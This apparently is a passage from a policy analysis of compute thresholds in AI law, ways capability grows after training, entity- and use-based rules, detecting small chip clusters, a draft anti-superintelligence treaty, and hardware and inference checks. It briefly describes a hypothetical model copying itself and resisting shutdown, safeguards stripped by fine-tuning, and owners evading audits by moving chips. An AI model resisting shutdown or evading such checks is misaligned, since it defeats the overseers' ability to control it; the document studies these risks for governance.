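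Llama 3.1 405B is above the higher European threshold, but extra scrutiny of it would protect nobody today, since anyone can download better models that took less compute to train. The burden on Meta is modest because it can afford the paperwork and can ask the Commission to reconsider. A weather model or speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the lower European threshold, but the Commission doesn't count it as general-purpose if it can do only that job.

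The thresholds also miss some capable models, which is more serious. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, but its training compute is below every threshold in the table, while Grok 4's is above them all. GPT-5 was one of the most capable models in the world when it came out, but if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is right, a new model with the same compute would not be a "frontier model" under California's law. The estimate would only have to be 50% higher to cross that threshold. OpenAI knows the true figure, but outsiders can't easily check it.

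The early version of AlphaFold was trained with about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of even the old federal threshold for biology models. It shows that a model can excel at one part of biology with training compute far below all of these thresholds, although AlphaFold itself is not a weapon.

Heim and Koessler's defence therefore works better for false alarms than for misses. A regulator can examine a harmless model and decide it needs no further scrutiny, but may never hear about a dangerous one below the threshold. Legislators acknowledged this problem in SB 53's findings, warning that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

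### How a fixed line ages

As training methods improve, each capability takes less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a capability that needed C₀ needs

C₀ / r^t

A tenfold fall therefore takes 1 / log₁₀ r years. The table uses r = 3 and r = 60, the ends of the range of estimates for algorithmic progress, and r = 10 in between. It starts from a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP.

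| Yearly fall | Time until it needs 10^24 | Time until it needs 10^23 | Compute needed after 2.4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 4 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 5 × 10^20 |

The last column covers the time since the EU published the AI Act in July 2024. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that cost $22 million in chip time then would cost about $1.6 million now at the same chip prices. Developers with small budgets may gain less than these rates suggest, but costs are clearly falling.

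A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training budgets grow. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of those will be well behind the best models of their day, so the same threshold will produce more false alarms as well as more misses.

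Updating the threshold can't fix both problems. The EU would have had to cut its threshold to 7 × 10^23 FLOP by now, at the slowest rate, to keep covering a fixed dangerous capability, and that would bring in Qwen3-8B and many small developers. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the frontier, but the law would then stop covering models with older dangerous capabilities, as it would under Hooker's moving threshold.

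Frequent updates to compute thresholds wouldn't remove the differences between developers either. Kimi K2.5 used 86 times less training compute than Grok 4, a far larger saving than half a year of algorithmic progress would explain, even if that progress cut the compute needed 60-fold each year.

Existing laws are mostly designed to follow the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, to keep them at the frontier. The European Commission can change the EU's thresholds without a new act of parliament, and can take better algorithms and hardware into account. Its guidelines define "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed level, so a model that can help make a weapon could lose that status when better models arrive, although it would be just as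 dangerous as before.

### Capability gained after training

Kembery also raises the more basic objection that a finished model can become more capable without any change in its training compute. Goemans and colleagues call these "non-model gains" and describe three sources, including extra computation at inference, such as longer reasoning or more attempts, and the software around a model. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code for a spying campaign.

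The third source is special assets that the developer never had, such as classified data or unusual equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by as much as using 1,000 times more pre-training compute would. If that held for a dangerous task, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP could perform the task as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

None of the thresholds includes computation at inference. Using illustrative rather than measured figures, Ansari suggests in *Beyond Training* (2026) that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. Ansari also cites work on other ways to get around a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of old models and enlarging a finished one. He still considers training compute useful for deciding which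 models to look at first.

The AI Act deals with part of this. Only providers of models above the upper compute threshold have to keep assessing a model's risks for as long as it is in use, which should include new ways of getting more capability out of it. The guidelines set a separate compute threshold for companies that modify someone else's model, but better prompts and software don't count toward it because they use no training compute.

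Defenders of thresholds can reply that the base model still limits what these additions achieve. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They want to keep rules for models and add rules for the systems built on them, the companies behind them, the cloud services that run them and the agents that act on people's behalf. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which might benefit if other companies took on some of the responsibility, though several of their proposals would also bind Google.

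Rules for cloud services could address inference directly. A provider could check its customers' identities and look for a suspicious request combined with a sudden jump in computation. Goemans and colleagues warn that this raises serious privacy problems, and that heavy use may soon be too common to stand out. These checks also wouldn't reach someone running a small model at home.

### Rules for companies instead of models

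In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a trigger based on the company instead of the training run. The law would apply to large companies that develop frontier AI, identified for instance by how much they spend on AI research. It would cover how they manage risk across all their work, including security, internal use of unreleased models and how staff raise concerns.

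Regulating companies rather than individual models fits how companies now build AI. A developer may train a teacher model, use it to write data for a student model, and then run the student inside a larger system. With a rule for companies, regulators don't need to decide where one model ends and the next begins, and a developer can't escape the rule by keeping each training run just below a threshold. The rule also covers models that the company uses only internally.

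The heavier duties in the state laws already depend on a developer's revenue. New York originally defined a large developer by $100 million of total compute spending, then switched to California's test of $500 million in revenue. I think the change makes it harder to catch risk early, because a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train an enormous model before it sells anything. That laboratory would have to publish basic reports, but not a safety framework. A test based on research spending would apply the heavier duties to it.

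Goemans and colleagues say entity rules also work poorly for open-weight models and for development spread across many groups, where no single company is responsible. Licences could protect established companies from competitors, and a safety department can complete paperwork without improving safety.

### Rules for uses

The remaining approach is to regulate what people do with AI, in line with Frazier and Reddie's emphasis on context. For example, a hospital's diagnostic system would have to meet the same standard whatever model it ran on.

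The AI Act also contains rules of this kind. It bans some practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Those rules will now apply in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Rules on how AI is used suit lawful organisations that want to avoid harming people by accident. They do much less about deliberate attacks, which are already crimes, or about a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone has put it to use.

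To compare the approaches, suppose someone takes an open-weight model the size of Qwen3-8B and trains it further until it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The model's total training compute is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

| | If a ten-person company makes it | If a large frontier developer makes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU compute threshold | No presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission could designate it | The same |
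| State compute thresholds | No duties | No duties for this model |
| Entity rules | No duties, because the company is too small | The company's safety duties apply |
| Use rules | Clinics and laboratories that use it have duties, but an attacker ignores them | The same |

Almost none of these rules cover the small company. Designation is the only rule in the table that might apply to its model before someone misuses it, and the Commission would first have to learn that the model exists. California only encourages developers to report serious incidents with models below its threshold.

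A duty to test every model for this ability would close the gap, but it would fall on thousands of developers whose models have nothing to do with biology. The 2023 order's lower threshold for biological models was more targeted because it tied the compute threshold to the kind of training data. It would still have missed this example, since Qwen3-8B was trained mostly on ordinary text. A better rule might require safety tests from anyone who trains a capable model on the hazardous data, however little compute they use.

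## Checking compliance when capable models need little hardware

A rule for small training runs works only if someone can detect them. Outsiders can use satellite images to see the buildings used for a frontier run, but finding a few dozen chips in an office requires sales records, informants or a search. Running a finished model may take even fewer chips.

### Finding data centres from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers with no official powers find and measure AI data centres. They start with news reports, company statements and building permits. Then they check satellite photographs for cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

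The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies almost exactly the same figure. Dividing the electricity supplied to a site's computers by the power used per chip, including the chip's share of the server's power, gives a rough number of chips. Estimates from cooling equipment can be badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building that size. They now think that about four in five of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

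On 3 December 2026 the researchers' database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. The rest may be missing because they have concentrated on American sites that opened in 2024 or later, rather than because it is hidden. But they say they may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts, and 100 megawatts is enough to run about 80,000 H100s, not counting cooling. Photographs also don't show who is renting the chips.

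Sales records can reveal smaller clusters, because chip and server makers know who their customers are. Cloud providers know more, since they bill by the chip-hour and can see how many chips a customer has connected. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but cloud records don't cover chips that a company owns, and a customer can split its orders between providers. American export law already draws on such records. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China to be approved case by case. According to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must describe how the buyer checks its customers' identities and list certain remote users.

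### A treaty that starts at 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for checking small clusters. It contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, intended to stop anyone building AI that far exceeds human ability at every mental task. States would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power or chip memory than 16 H100s would have to register the chips and keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would not sign this today.

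Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the compute of near-frontier models in mid-2025, to leave room for better methods. The chip limit follows from the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP in a week and the upper limit of 10^24 in two years, so someone with an unregistered cluster could break the lower limit but would find it impractical to break the upper one.

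The table applies the treaty to existing models as if each were a new run, and then lowers both training limits to a tenth.

| | Training compute | Under the draft treaty | With limits ten times lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of AlphaFold | 10^20 FLOP | No oversight | No oversight |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 1.8 × 10^21 | No oversight | Needs approval |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Banned |
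| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | Banned | Banned |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Banned | Banned |

The treaty would therefore ban training a model as small as Qwen3-8B, although people could keep using the existing model. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilisation, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $22,000. A university team repeating the largest Pythia run, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, would have to hand over its code and give inspectors access to its data. It would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site.

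The chip limit would affect anyone with three eight-chip servers in one building, which could include a university, a start-up or a hospital. An owner with fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice, and broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction. The rules would also cover military and intelligence data centres, with less intrusive checks.

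Scher and colleagues rate how well each sign would help a government find clusters in its own country:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Satellite images | Power use | Sales records | Inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Very useful | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Very useful | Somewhat | Very useful | Very useful |
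| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Somewhat | No use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | No use | No use | Somewhat | Very useful |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | No use | No use | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | No use | No use | No use | No use |

Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as a few home chargers for electric cars. To find clusters of that size, the paper proposes relying more on paying people to hand chips in, watching the black market and running sting operations. Smuggling makes this harder, because by the paper's estimate smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would fill more than 6,000 clusters of 16. The draft treaty allows 120 days for registering every cluster above the limit, but according to its appendix the smallest ones are expected to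 take until the second year, which I find more believable. Distributed training, in which separate sites share one run, could also weaken any limit on cluster size.

If governments also made the chip limit ten times lower, it would fall to 1.6 H100s, or about $50,000 worth of chips. Runs costing as little as $2,200 would need approval. If each inspection cost $10,000, that would be about 0.003 percent of the value of a 10,000-chip cluster worth $300 million, but 2 percent of the value of 16 chips and 20 percent of the value of 1.6. The search would also become more intrusive, because this limit is close to the last row of the table, where Scher and colleagues list no method that works.

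Governments might need such a limit soon. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one over two and a half years to give the same protection. This is why the treaty also restricts research into more efficient training.

### How ready the hardware checks are

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. Ansari rated 20 proposed checks, including these:

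| Check | What it does | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud records | Show who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Shows that a large cluster is running | Usable now, but can't identify AI training by itself |
| Inspection | Confirms how many chips are on site | Usable now |
| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Chip register | Tracks each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
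| Secure enclaves | Prove which program a chip ran | Need research |
| On-chip meters | Count a chip's operations | Need research |
| Off-switches | Stop a chip that has no valid licence | Need research |
| Shared cryptographic keys | Let a run start only if several governments approve | Speculative |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the answer but can't make a distant chip seem close. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

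The US Congress is considering a law of this kind, the Chip Security Act, to combat smuggling. The semiconductor industry's trade group called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

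The bill would let the government choose other methods instead, such as periodic audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the chips first. The objection is sensible, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

Off-switches would give governments more power. In one design, each chip has a licence for a set amount of computation. Thousands of small circuits on the chip count down that allowance, and the chip stops working when it runs out unless a regulator renews the licence. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about half a percent of an H100's transistors. The political problem is harder than the engineering, because whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's computing, and few governments would accept the United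 States having that power.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a chip, could one day let a developer prove what it ran without revealing its data. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, the enclaves on AI chips could not yet cover a job spread over several chips, so they were no use for checking a frontier run.

Until such tools mature, Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will have to be at the data centre all the time, or that the chips will have to stay switched off. Inspectors could also connect the chips with slow cables. Training needs chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so the owner could still run existing models but could not easily train a large new one.

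No check would completely stop a determined state from tampering with chips. Ansari argues that checks don't have to, provided that tampering leaves traces. A government laboratory could alter a few chips by hand but not many thousands. He worries more about a hidden flaw introduced by a state at the factory, because every chip in the production run would have it.

### Why use is harder to monitor than training

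A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett points out that a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory unregistered, and the weights of the largest open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes. People could therefore run some of the best open models on hardware that inspectors would not see.

Scher and colleagues accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much just by running. That judgement is much less convincing now, because closed models have since become far better at hacking and an internal version of Claude has proved that VP ≠ VNP. Scher and colleagues also warned that the longer capabilities advanced before a treaty, the harder it would be to monitor how models were used.

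Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many. The draft treaty would let people keep using released models, but would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP and require monitoring above 10^22. Someone could still train Qwen3-8B on another 200 billion tokens without reaching the lower limit or having to tell anyone, and that is more than enough to teach it a dangerous speciality.

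If weights are shared with only a small group, the authorities might still stop them spreading further, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. The worst case is a dangerous model that can copy itself to new computers and resist being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, though even those measures might fail.

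### Watching how people use models

Barnett describes two ways to oversee inference. One is to monitor for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research. The other is to check that chips run only approved models. The second seems better for privacy, because an inspector has to identify the model but doesn't have to read anyone's questions. However, it would not stop someone from using an approved model to cause harm.

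In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 possible checks on inference and finds that 15 rely on technology that large providers already use commercially. Providers count the tokens in each request, log which account sent it, filter answers, limit how fast a customer sends requests, and can cut a customer off. Proving to an outsider that a particular model produced a particular answer is harder. Secure enclaves could do this within two or three years, while purely mathematical proofs may take five to ten.

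These ratings assume that the provider cooperates. Ansari judges none of the 20 checks adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also remove its built-in safeguards. The ratings cover only models served by large commercial providers, not a model on someone's own computer. Inference oversight would therefore be most useful for the most capable closed models, whose owners already control access.

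### Privacy, research and the case for early limits

Critics of wide monitoring object that ordinary hardware has too many legitimate uses. Records of requests to a model can also reveal a person's illnesses or a company's plans, whereas records of a training run mostly concern its developer. Ansari cites a warning that lowering compute limits far enough to block dangerous small models would "significantly disrupt" academic and business work. He also cites the internet policy scholar Milton Mueller, who calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of computing infrastructure. Established AI companies could use that control against academic and open-source researchers.

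Scher and colleagues share part of this objection. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They propose limiting large training runs early, so that dangerous models never exist and nobody has to search homes for them. Barnett likewise argues that it costs far less not to train such a model than to contain it afterwards. Aguirre would put both training and use under an international agency. Chips would report their computation directly to the agency, which could lower the limit as methods improve.

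Early limits protect household privacy much better than research freedom. Under the draft treaty, nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and officials would interview the people able to do it. The authors estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people. If governments dropped those restrictions, better methods would soon force the chip limit down towards the level of ordinary computers. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would affect very few researchers, but it would also allow models much more capable than those the authors already want to stop.

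The argument for early limits also assumes that they take effect before a dangerous model exists. It is already too late for limits to prevent some kinds of hacking, since anyone can download GLM-5.3, which can turn published security fixes into working attacks. There may still be time to prevent the loss of human control that Scher and colleagues fear most.
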